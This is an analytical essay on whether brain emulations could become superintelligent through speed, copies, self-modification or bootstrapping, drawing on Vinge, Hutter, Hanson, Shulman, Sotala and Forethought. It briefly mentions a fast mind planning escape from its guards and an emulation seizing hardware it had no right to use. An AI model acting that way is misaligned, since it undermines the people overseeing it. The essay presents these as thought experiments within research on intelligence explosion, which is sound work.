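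History gives some support to the idea that speed and copies amount to superintelligence. Unmodified human minds produced all existing science, and they mostly needed time and each other to do it. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. A community of physicists running at 100 times human speed would experience those 228 years in about two years and three months. If it made comparable progress, people outside would struggle to explain how it fell short of superintelligence.

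### The fast dog

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge was less impressed by speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman". He still considered it dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than her guards would have years to plan for every few minutes of theirs. But he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what the dog would experience as a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh similarly argued in 2016 that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess.

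If some possible mind is as far above people as people are above dogs, some problems may be unsolvable by any amount of human thought. One reply is that humans have already crossed a threshold that dogs haven't. Bostrom (1997) points out in *Genius dogs*, an email to a mailing list, that any normal person with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation by following simple rules. So if someone gave the engineer the program of a much better mind, she could work through it by hand.

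In practice, this wouldn't help her. If the better mind needed 6×10^17 operations per second of thought, as in the reference case, and she took ten seconds over each operation, working through one second of its thought would take her 190 billion years. Her 1,000 fast copies would need 19 million years, even if they divided the work perfectly. She also might not understand the result, and she would still need to get the program.

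A better reply is that human thought accumulates. People write things down and invent notation, so a student can now learn in a week what took mathematicians centuries to find. Dogs have done nothing similar in thousands of years. The dog analogy is therefore a poor guide to how much additional human thinking could achieve, but this doesn't prove that human thinking could reach every idea. A person can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Notes help with checking a long argument, but some ideas might occur only to a mind that could hold hundreds of items together, though nobody can give a confirmed example.

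### Hutter's two explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a virtual society of uploaded people and asks what they and the biological people outside would notice.

1. If the society's computing resources stay fixed, it will still produce new inventions and fashions. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in this case, even with better algorithms.
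2. If extra resources speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for them except that the outside world seems to slow down.
3. If the extra resources go into adding inhabitants, no individual has more computing power than before, so individual intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.
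4. People outside would see everything inside speed up. They could replay recordings in slow motion for a while, but would eventually fall too far behind. The society would also have reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

He concludes that computing resources could explode without anybody, inside or outside, observing an explosion of intelligence.

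The second step seems right, but it doesn't show that the speed was useless. If the fast society cures a disease in five years instead of 50, patients outside get the cure 45 years sooner, even if the researchers feel no cleverer. The engineer would also have contact with the outside world. Hutter considers an agent that is sped up while its environment is not. He finds that it makes better decisions by the environment's clock, because it has longer to think about each one, but it gets less information per hour of its own time. At ten times human speed, the engineer would wait ten subjective days for a daily report. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much she could do with so little information, however long she thought about it.

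Robin Hanson's *Hutter on Singularity* disputes the fourth step. Farming societies changed faster than foraging ones, and industrial cities changed faster still. Outsiders found these societies harder to understand as change sped up, but there was no sharp point at which understanding became impossible.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that no mind can beat. Chess has one too, though nobody has enough computing power to find it by searching every possible game. Hutter uses a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all the problems it might face and gives a score I between 0 and 1. On this scale, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small, but on the scale 1/(1−I) the same improvement is a rise from 10 to 100. Whether intelligence "explodes" therefore depends partly on how it is measured. Hutter thinks it unlikely that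 humans are already close to the maximum. If they were, better minds could differ from ours only in speed and information.

### Why copies add less than their number

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, argues that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can. In its example, ten people looking for the same fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person running at ten times human speed will find it ten times sooner.

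One reason is that some steps have to wait for others. The engineer can't choose the pumps for a power station before she knows how much heat it will produce. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes the effect using Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If n workers can share a fraction f of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of:

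1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a design would take the engineer 20 years alone, and she could divide 95% of the work among copies of herself. With 1,000 copies running at her own speed, the work would go 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6, times as fast. No number of copies could raise that factor above 20, because one year of sequential work would remain. Running the copies faster would shorten that year too. The table shows how long the same job takes for different groups that each put in 10,000 person-years per calendar year.

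| Copies | Speed of each | Time to finish the 20-year job |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | human speed | just over a year |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 37 days |
| 100 | 100 times | 4 days |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 25 hours |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 18 hours |

Sotala also gives John Gustafson's reply, that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. In the 20 years that one engineer needs for one design, 1,000 copies at human speed could do the sequential year of work and then 19,000 person-years of shared work, enough to develop 1,000 alternative designs and pick the best. Copies help much more with exploring many designs than with finishing one sooner.

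The table assumes that the sequential year consists of thinking. If the engineer spends it waiting for a metal part to show fatigue, neither speed nor copies will shorten it, and every group in the table takes a year and about 17 hours. Copies could only test more parts at once, given enough laboratories. Fast minds would therefore gain most in mathematics and programming, where they can check their ideas on a computer.

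The same problem affects the classic argument for a speed explosion, in which digital researchers double their own speed every two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds four years. Sotala notes that the time needed to build the computers could prevent this explosion. If building each generation took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years, and no doubling could take less than three months.

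Copies of one person also share her blind spots. Suppose the engineer overlooks a fifth of the serious flaws in a design. Five equally careful reviewers with unrelated blind spots would all miss about one flaw in 3,000, but five copies of her might all miss nearly one in five. Her owner could train the copies differently or emulate several people. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson warns that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind.

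The copies would also have to keep up with one another's work. If each person-year of work produced one report that took a day to read, the 1,000 copies would write 10,000 reports in a calendar year. Reading them all would take one copy 27 years of her own time, but she would experience only ten years in that calendar year. The copies would need summaries, managers and specialists, as any large organisation does.

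Human science may already have this problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims, based on data he hadn't published, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor. He blames poor organisation. Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks the easy discoveries were made first. An early experiment needed little more than a sheet of graphene with a few wires attached, whereas later ones involved stacking several delicate layers without damaging them.

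If the problem is organisation, one very fast mind could largely avoid it. But if the remaining problems are harder, the next 10,000 person-years will achieve less than the last 10,000 did, whether they come from a faster mind or from more copies.

### Organisations of copies that share goals

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies could escape many of the costs of human organisations. By a superorganism he means a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group would have several advantages over a company:

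- Its members could always work at their best. The owner saves the engineer's state when she is rested and absorbed in her work, starts a fresh copy from it for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. That seems reasonable, since a year has 8,760 hours and a typical engineer works about 2,000 of them.
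- It could experiment with education on a huge scale. At ten times human speed, a four-year degree takes under five months. The owner could try 20 teaching methods on 50 copies each, and use the best graduate as the template for the next round.
- Its members could trust one another. The owner could test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively, and the copies could agree to deletion before their values drifted apart. They could then keep secrets and honour agreements without courts to enforce them.

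All this depends on the engineer accepting deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. An emulation who thought deletion meant death might refuse to be a temporary copy, although Shulman notes some people would accept death for a cause they valued.

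Hanson replies that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, with few drawbacks. A copy could agree before its creation to what it would receive and when its life would end. He expects a group that keeps returning to one central version to innovate much less, because the version that does best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist.

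Shulman's case is strongest for problems that come from conflicting interests, such as having to supervise staff who would rather be doing something else. Shared goals don't shorten sequential steps or reduce the number of reports to read. Frequently deleting copies also works badly for research, much of which consists of one person learning about a problem over months. Shulman proposes saving a new state after the copy has learned what she needs, but by then she is becoming a specialist, and the merging problem returns.

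### Which forms speed and copies can deliver

A mind that runs fast enough is a speed superintelligence by definition, though ten times human speed is a borderline case. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) sets a harder test, which is to far outdo the best humans in practically every field, including social skills. The engineer would fail this test at ten times human speed, just as a weak chess player with ten times as long to think still loses to the world champion. At 10,000 times human speed, the engineer could fit 40 years of practice into a day and a half. She might then pass the test in many fields, but probably not in those where the best performers depend on rare talent.

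Copies can amount to collective superintelligence only if they are very numerous or very fast, because the group has to far outdo any existing organisation. Some large companies already employ more than 10,000 researchers. A million copies at 100 times human speed would be a much stronger candidate, since they would do 100 million person-years of work a year, more than all the world's researchers. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they aren't intellects and do badly at some things that any person can do, such as holding a conversation. A group of fast copies could at least choose one member to talk and have the others advise her between sentences.

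Quality superintelligence requires changing the mind itself. If some problem is as far beyond the engineer as a theorem is beyond a chimpanzee, more copies of her won't solve it directly. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so the copies might still solve it indirectly. For example, the 1,000 copies could spend their 10,000 person-years studying how the engineer's brain works and trying to build a better one.

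## What an emulation needs to improve its own mind

A program can change any value in the emulated engineer's mind, because all of them are stored in computer memory. No drug or surgeon could have altered the original engineer so precisely. But someone has to know which values to change, and the people who made the emulation may not. In his Extropy article, Hanson compared emulating a brain to porting software that nobody understands. He therefore expects emulations to add equipment on the outside while changing little on the inside. He notes that evolution also mostly left old brain systems alone and built new ones around them.

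Sotala is more hopeful. He lists the advantages a digital mind might have over a human one in four groups:

- Hardware: the mind can run faster or do more things in parallel.
- Self-improvement: it can adopt better algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and edit its own motivation.
- Cooperation: it can copy itself, share goals completely with its copies, communicate more clearly and pass on skills directly.
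- Freedom from human handicaps: it can remove biases that come from limited computing power, from assuming that other minds are human, or from wanting to be popular.

The engineer needs only more chips to get speed and copies. Sotala acknowledges that nearly everything else on the list depends on how easy minds are to modify. He expects emulations to be harder to modify than AI systems designed to be understood.

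The table gives five ways she could change, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Change | Extra hardware | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same mind more cheaply | None | Programming and chip design |
| Adjust existing settings | Almost none for the edit, at least 44,000 H100s to test it alongside her | Which settings affect thinking, and how |
| Add 10% more neurons | 4,400 H100s | How new neurons should connect and learn |
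| Attach outside software | About 16 H100s for a large language model | None if she uses a screen, but a direct link requires knowing what her neurons' signals mean |
| Design a different kind of mind | Unknown | What makes a mind intelligent |

### Making the same mind cheaper to run

The engineer can improve the program that runs her brain without understanding her brain. She needs to know about chips, programming and the equations for neurons and synapses, and the people who built the emulation must already have known all of this.

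However, reducing the arithmetic alone would not save chips or make her think faster. Neurons account for about half of the reference case's 6×10^17 FLOP/s, so updating them a tenth as often would nearly halve the total. But her owner would still need 44,000 H100s to hold the working state, and moving data already takes longer than the arithmetic. To save chips, she has to shrink the state. Cutting each synapse from 20 bytes to 10 would let two copies run on the same chips, each with half the memory bandwidth.

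Better algorithms have sometimes made programs much faster. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But those programmers could use any method that produced a good plan, whereas the engineer's program has to reproduce the behavior of the same neurons and synapses.

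She also has to check that a version that needs less computation is still her. If she starts the old and new programs from the same saved state, their spikes will probably soon diverge even if the change is harmless, because it would alter how some numbers are rounded. A fairer test is whether the new version differs from the old one more than the old one differs from itself after a tiny disturbance.

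### Compressing her into a smaller network

Distillation means training a small neural network to imitate a larger system, in this case the emulation. The network doesn't have to reproduce her neurons and synapses, so it could in principle need far less computation. The reference case needs 6×10^17 FLOP/s, 600 times Carlsmith's estimate of what is probably enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. If distillation could reduce the requirement to that estimate, the 44,000 H100s could run about 2,900 copies of her on 15 chips each.

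The gap suggests that compression is possible but does not prove it. Carlsmith's figure assumes suitable software, which nobody has, and does not cover memory. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or one bit for every 18 of her synapses. The network would have to discard nearly all the detail in her brain while keeping whatever makes her think as she does.

How well this works depends on what the network can learn from. djbinder, whose post supplied the reference case, writes that if the brain divides cleanly into regions, programmers can train a small network for each region on the spikes going in and out, which provide a vast amount of data. If they can use only her behaviour, they get much less data. At one word a second and about 10 bits of information per word, she would take 30,000 years to write 1.2 terabytes. Training the network on other people's writing first would help,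 but the network would fill the gaps in her data with what people in general would do.

Long-term behaviour is the hardest part to distil. djbinder guesses that distilling a person's next few seconds of responses would be affordable compared with creating the emulation, but is much less confident about distilling how her beliefs and memories change over months. A network might answer every question today as she would, but learn differently from the answers it gets. To train it on how she changes over a year, the full emulation has to live through that year, which would cost about $770 million in chip rental at human speed. The data would also cover only her responses to that year's events. djbinder adds that if the emulation is conscious, using years of her life as training data raises serious moral concerns.

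### Whether she can hold a complete description of herself

An emulation needs some description of its own mind to change it deliberately. A complete description seems impossible at first, because it would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on without end.

The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that programs can avoid this regress. His method resembles the following instruction:

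Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out again in full, including the quoted part. This works because the same words are used once as an instruction and once as text to copy. A program can do the same with a stored passage of its own code. As *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains, Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer to run it. By his theorem, as stated in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009), every computable way of transforming one program into another leaves the output of at least one program unchanged. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had access to its own full text.

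An easier option for the engineer is to save her working state to disk. The 3.5-petabyte file describes her completely as she was at that moment. She could look up any synapse in it, but she could never know the whole file. Reading it at one synapse a second would take 5.4 million years, so she would need software to search and summarise it.

Running the description takes much more hardware than storing it. Her 44,000 H100s are already full, and a second copy needs another 3.5 petabytes of fast memory. A more efficient simulation might need less, but any shortcut that let the copy run on less hardware without changing what it does would let her run on less too. *Fixed-point tile sets* gives a small example of the same overhead, constructing a set of patterned tiles that simulates itself but needs a large block of real tiles for each simulated one.

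To run a complete simulation of herself at her own speed, the engineer therefore needs at least another 44,000 H100s, or 88,000 in total. An owner with only 44,000 could run the two copies in turns, giving each half the time. Saving one copy and loading the other would take about 16 seconds if each chip had a disk that moved 10 gigabytes a second. The engineer could then study recordings of her double but never watch it live.

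### Adjusting existing settings

The smallest changes to an emulation's mind alter numbers that the program already stores. Sotala suggests that an emulation could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. To imitate a drug that weakens one type of synapse, for example, the program could multiply the strength of those synapses by 0.9. This takes no extra memory and almost no processing.

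Some useful edits might be this simple. An edit that prevented mental fatigue would let her concentrate for longer, though it wouldn't make her cleverer. Biases look harder to remove. Sotala gives the example of a person who, when asked how much a company will grow, answers the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. That habit presumably depends on a great many synapses, and nobody knows how to find them.

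djbinder doubts that altered emulations would stay sane. Drugs and small genetic differences already change people's personality and thinking, and making somebody much smarter would be a far bigger intervention. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might change as people do after long-term drug use, or enter a state that no biological brain can reach. djbinder thinks uploading could quite possibly produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane. Hanson similarly expects emulations that get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions slightly wrong to go crazy.

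These warnings show that most changes would be harmful, but also that small changes can greatly affect thinking, so some might be improvements. Evolution has probably already produced most of the single changes that would help without drawbacks. But the human brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and those limits don't apply to an engineer modifying an emulation.

A failed edit needn't harm an emulation, because she can try it on a copy and keep the original. Edits that seem to succeed are more dangerous. Sotala describes wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it isn't. For instance, an emulation distressed by her friends' deaths might give herself the delusion that they are still alive, and then might not want to undo the change.

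### What a safe edit costs

To test an edit to its own mind carefully, an emulation needs a saved copy to go back to, a second running copy with the edit, and enough time to see whether the edited copy still learns normally. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain forms and removes them over days to weeks, so a test that lasts one afternoon could miss damage to long-term memory.

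Suppose each full test covers four weeks of her life. An unedited copy should live through the same four weeks, because otherwise nobody could tell which changes came from the edit. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour and human speed.

| Step | Resources | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a saved copy | 3.5 PB of cloud storage | $70,000 a month |
| Check an edited copy for one hour | 44,000 H100s | $88,000 |
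| Run an edited copy for four weeks | 44,000 H100s | $59 million |
| Run an edited and an unedited copy for four weeks | 88,000 H100s | $118 million |
| Run 16 of each for four weeks | 1.4 million H100s | $1.9 billion |

The last row accounts for chance differences between copies. Two identical copies would soon have slightly different thoughts and get different results on the same work. If an edit helps by about as much as results normally vary between copies, the owner needs roughly 16 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Fewer copies might be enough if each did many tasks, because their results would vary less. Running the 32 copies one after another on 44,000 chips would take almost two and a half years.

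Short checks can eliminate the worst edits first. Suppose the emulation has 1,000 settings that affect whole classes of neurons or synapses, and the owner tries raising and lowering each one. Checking the 2,000 edited copies for an hour each would cost $176 million. But some edits might help only in combination. There are about two million ways to change two settings at once, and checking each of those for an hour would cost about $176 billion.

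Sotala imagines a mind experimenting on thousands or even millions of copies of itself. Millions is unrealistic in the reference case, because all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could hold only about 450 copies at once. Running a million four-week tests on those chips would take about 170 years. The engineer therefore can't find improvements by blind search and needs some theory of which edits are worth trying.

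A four-week test could also miss an edit that makes her slightly more suspicious of colleagues each month and ruins her after five years. Sotala recognises that some changes could cause long-term problems and proposes intensive, extended tests. At human speed, a five-year test of one edited copy would cost nearly $4 billion.

### Adding neurons

Increasing her neurons by 10% while keeping the same number of synapses per neuron means adding 8.6 billion neurons and 17 trillion synapses. These additions need 350 terabytes of memory and about 6×10^16 FLOP/s, which takes 4,400 H100s. Doubling her neurons would take 44,000 more H100s than she uses now. If each neuron instead stayed connected to the same fraction of the others, doubling her neurons would quadruple her synapses, and she would need about 176,000 H100s in total.

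The evidence that bigger brains are more intelligent is mixed. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours and that their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He suspects human brains are organised differently, with a more general ability to learn.

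Organisation is also the main problem for the engineer. New neurons with random connections would mostly add noise, and nobody has a wiring diagram for a better version of her. A more cautious method is to connect the new neurons weakly and let her brain's plasticity shape what they do. Children's brains do something similar as they develop, but over years and in a particular sequence. Hanson thought early uploading technology probably wouldn't be able to model brain development correctly, and enlarging an adult brain might also depend on knowing how brains develop. Testing the 10% increase for a year would cost about $850 million.

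More neurons also might not let her hold more items in mind at once. Sotala suggests that extra parallel processing might act like a larger working memory, but someone would first have to find out which circuits set the limit.

### Attaching outside software

A large language model running on 16 H100s would add less than 0.04% to the engineer's hardware. She could use it through a simulated screen and keyboard, so nobody would need to understand her brain. Biological engineers can use language models too, so the model would give her little advantage over them unless she runs faster than a biological brain.

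A direct link could carry much more information. The computer can easily read every spike in her brain, but interpreting them is hard. Sotala describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue shirt as blue in both yellow and red light, someone with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two very different-looking programs calculate the same thing.

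To build one, programmers would need to know how to present such a perception to the rest of her brain. She might do part of that work herself by learning. People learn to read Braille with their fingertips although their brains didn't evolve to do it, so she might learn to use a new stream of signals if it arrived through neurons that already handle touch or vision. This looks like the most promising way to extend her mind without fully understanding it. It also fits Hanson's view of how brains evolved.

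Chalmers allows that a brain embedded in a sophisticated enough environment could form an "extended mind" with far greater abilities than the brain alone. But if the attached software does the difficult thinking and the emulation only approves its answers, the software may be superintelligent while the emulation is not. djbinder expects purpose-built AI systems to outclass emulations at almost any intellectual work, which would make this outcome likely.

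### Proving improvements instead of testing them

She might try to prove that an edit is an improvement instead of testing it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical machine that works this way. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a formal measure of success called a utility function. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its software, its surroundings and the resources each action uses, including the search for proofs.

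A second part of the program, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than leaving everything as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher.

The proof also has to show that waiting for a better replacement isn't worthwhile, because leaving everything as it is includes continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal. The change is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the machine has to ignore any change it can't prove to be an improvement with the time and memory it has. Some improvements may have no proof at all, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

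The main practical problem is the time the search takes. If the search tries every possible proof in order of length, that time grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs to find. There are 1.3×10^30 possible strings of just 100 bits, or about 12 typed characters. If the reference machine's 44,000 H100s could check one string per operation, trying them all would take about 14,000 years, and each extra bit would double that.

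Schmidhuber's searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, so it can find a long proof quickly if a short program produces it. But each extra bit in a program halves the share of time the search gives it.

The axioms would have to describe the engineer's 3.5 petabytes of working state, and the utility function would have to define precisely what counts as better thinking. Running an edited brain might also be the quickest way to establish what it will do. Proof suits the first route much better, because a programmer may be able to prove that a faster way of updating synapses always gives the same result as the old one. In 2006, Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* reported that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine.

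*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. This doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases, but it helps explain why recent self-improving AI systems rely on tests. In the results the paper reviews, some language models stopped improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers, and some got worse without an outside check. Even systems that rewrite their own code depended on benchmarks that people had designed.

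Zhang and colleagues think a system needs enough access to its own workings before it can keep improving itself without help. The engineer has complete access, but she has the same problem checking her edits. An edit that made her more confident in bad designs might look like a success to her and to any copies with the same edit. Her tests need answers that don't depend on her opinion, such as whether a bridge stands up or a proof passes a computer check.

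### Designing a different kind of mind

Chalmers argues that progress beyond human-level intelligence requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because making an emulation of the engineer more accurate can't make it cleverer than she was. Machine learning looks more extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train a system for longer.

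He nevertheless expects emulation to help, since fast copies could search for an extendible method and study brain simulations to learn how thinking works. Emulation would then lead to superintelligence only through some other technique.

Hall gives a reason to think the copies could succeed. Critics call the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Early learning programs such as AM and Eurisko seemed promising but then stopped improving, and chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. Hall thinks the best counterexample is the scientific community, which outlives its members and replaces theories that limited earlier generations, with no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. He argues that anyone who can build one human-level mind can build a community of them.

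The engineer's owner could create a community by copying her, but it would have less variety than real science. Hall also thinks that the average person may fall just short of the ability needed for unlimited improvement, so it could matter a great deal whom the owner emulates. Someone who can build a mind equal to their own can't necessarily build a better one. Scientists have studied brains for more than a century without learning how to design a better one.

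The copies would have one large advantage over today's neuroscientists, because they could record every spike from all of an emulation's neurons at once. If each neuron fired once a second and each spike took 8 bytes to record, a day's recording would take up 59 petabytes, 17 times her working state. They could also save her state before she solves a problem, rerun the same few minutes with one circuit switched off, and see whether she still solves it. This weakens Hanson's argument that emulated brains would remain opaque. He himself expects the age of emulations to end once people either build human-level AI at a competitive cost or learn enough about how the brain is organised to alter it substantially.

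More data wouldn't guarantee understanding. Sotala asks whether general intelligence follows from a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of special tricks. If there is a compact theory, the copies might use it to design a much better mind in one step. Otherwise, they would have to improve one part at a time and run tests on the scale of those above. Even then, they might do better by applying what they had learned to machine learning, where designers can choose a system that is easier to study and takes less computation to test.

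The resulting system might contain nothing from the engineer's brain. In that case, the emulated engineer would have built a superintelligence without becoming one, and she would have to decide whether to replace herself with it.

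## Whether an emulation with little hardware could bootstrap

An emulation that starts with too little hardware might still bootstrap, which means using the ability it has to gain more ability or more hardware, and then doing so again. It could make its own program cheaper to run, so that the same chips support more thinking, or it could earn money and rent more chips. (It could also try to take hardware it had no right to use, which would give people a good reason to shut it down.)

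Suppose the emulated engineer's owner has 720 H100s instead of 44,000. Their fast memory can hold less than 2% of her working state. The rest has to stay in ordinary server memory, and the slow connection between that memory and the chips limits her to about 1/120 of human speed at best, or three days of thought a year.

### A simple growth model

Let R be the total research done on running emulations efficiently, in person-years. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much thinking one chip can support. The model assumes that A = R^r, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

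Now suppose that emulations do all the research on a fixed set of chips, so research proceeds in proportion to A. To double A, they have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But they also work twice as fast as they did then. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into 3.4 times the length of the first. For r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes 14 times as long as the first.

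The formula doesn't include the number of chips, so in this model having fewer chips makes growth take longer but doesn't change whether it speeds up. The table shows how long the first doubling of efficiency would take if people had done 1,000 person-years of research before the first emulation ran. The 1,000 is arbitrary, and a larger number would lengthen every entry in proportion.

| Hardware | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
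|---|---|---|---|
| 720 H100s, one emulation at 1/120 of human speed | 35,000 years | 65,000 years | 138,000 years |
| 44,000 H100s, one emulation at human speed | 290 years | 550 years | 1,150 years |
| 20 million H100s, 450 emulations at human speed | 8 months | 15 months | 2.6 years |

With r = 2, the engineer on 720 chips is on an accelerating path, but nobody would live to see it.

The last row is too generous because it assumes that 450 copies get 450 times as much done. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens after AI systems take over all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Its factor is 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The simple model sets p to 1. Forethought's median is 0.3, because parallel researchers duplicate one another's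 work and half of progress comes from experiments rather than thinking. With p at 0.3, the factors for r = 2 and r = 0.7 become 0.90 and 1.09, so growth still speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second, but much more gradually.

If p is low, a shortage of copies matters less than a shortage of speed. Under Forethought's assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, while having the same researchers think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 5.5.

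### What r might be

Nobody has measured r for brain emulation. Forethought estimates it for AI software by starting from Epoch AI's data on computer vision and making a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI (×2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning (×1.45) | 4 |
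| Computing for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger machines on which to find new algorithms (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up the easier improvements by 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60% chance that progress would at first speed up. It calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The two upward adjustments count gains that an emulation wouldn't get by reducing the computation it needs. A more efficient training method can produce a cleverer AI system, but a more efficient emulation of an engineer doesn't make the engineer cleverer. Without those two adjustments, the same calculation gives 1.4 × 3/4 × 9/16, or about 0.6, even before the last deduction. Each doubling would then take 1.6 times as long as the one before. This figure is very rough, since research on computer vision may be a poor guide to research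 on synapses, but it suggests that if an emulation only made itself more efficient, its progress would be more likely to slow down than to accelerate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI systems that can't yet do every part of AI research. In its model, better technology both gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The engineer's emulation starts with an advantage because she can already do any task that the original engineer did by thinking. But this also means she can't speed up by catching up with humans, so until she changes her mind's design, all her gains have to come from efficiency.

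Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of a rapid climb to superhuman intelligence rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough. The assumption that r would stay above 1 through many doublings is of this kind.

### The floor, and progress by other people

In the model, efficiency can grow forever, but no program could run the engineer's mind on a pocket calculator. Forethought accounts for such limits by lowering r by the same amount at each doubling, so that r reaches zero when efficiency reaches its limit.

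If Carlsmith's estimate of 15 H100s is the floor for a mind like hers, she can become at most 2,900 times as efficient as the reference case, or about 11.5 doublings. If r starts at 1.2, it would fall below 1 after two doublings, when she was four times as efficient. If r starts at 2, that would take about six doublings. Forethought's limit for AI is much higher, between 6 and 16 factors of ten, but it applies to how much more capable an AI system could become with the same computing for training, not to how little computing an existing mind could run on.

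Other people would also be making progress. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation today, and if that number stayed the same, they would do 60,000 times as much research per year as an emulation running at 1/120 of human speed. Her contribution would matter only if she became efficient enough to outwork them. If her mind were compressed to run on 15 chips, an owner with 44,000 chips could run 2,900 copies, far more than the number of outside researchers, while an owner with 720 chips could run only 48, about a tenth of that number. Once the model includes a floor and other researchers, a shortage of chips can determine whether an emulation ever drives its own improvement.

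She would probably gain more from waiting. If the memory on each chip keeps doubling every two years, 720 new chips could hold her entire working state in about 12 years. If she ran until then, she would have had only 36 days of thought, so her owner might as well save her to disk and spend the money on the new chips.

### Experiments that need computing

Research on an emulation also requires experiments, most of which involve running it. On the 720 chips, a four-week test of one edited and one unedited copy, run one after the other, would take 18 years, during which the engineer would have no chips to run on.

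Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula in which computing (K) and thinking (L) together determine the pace of progress (Y):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

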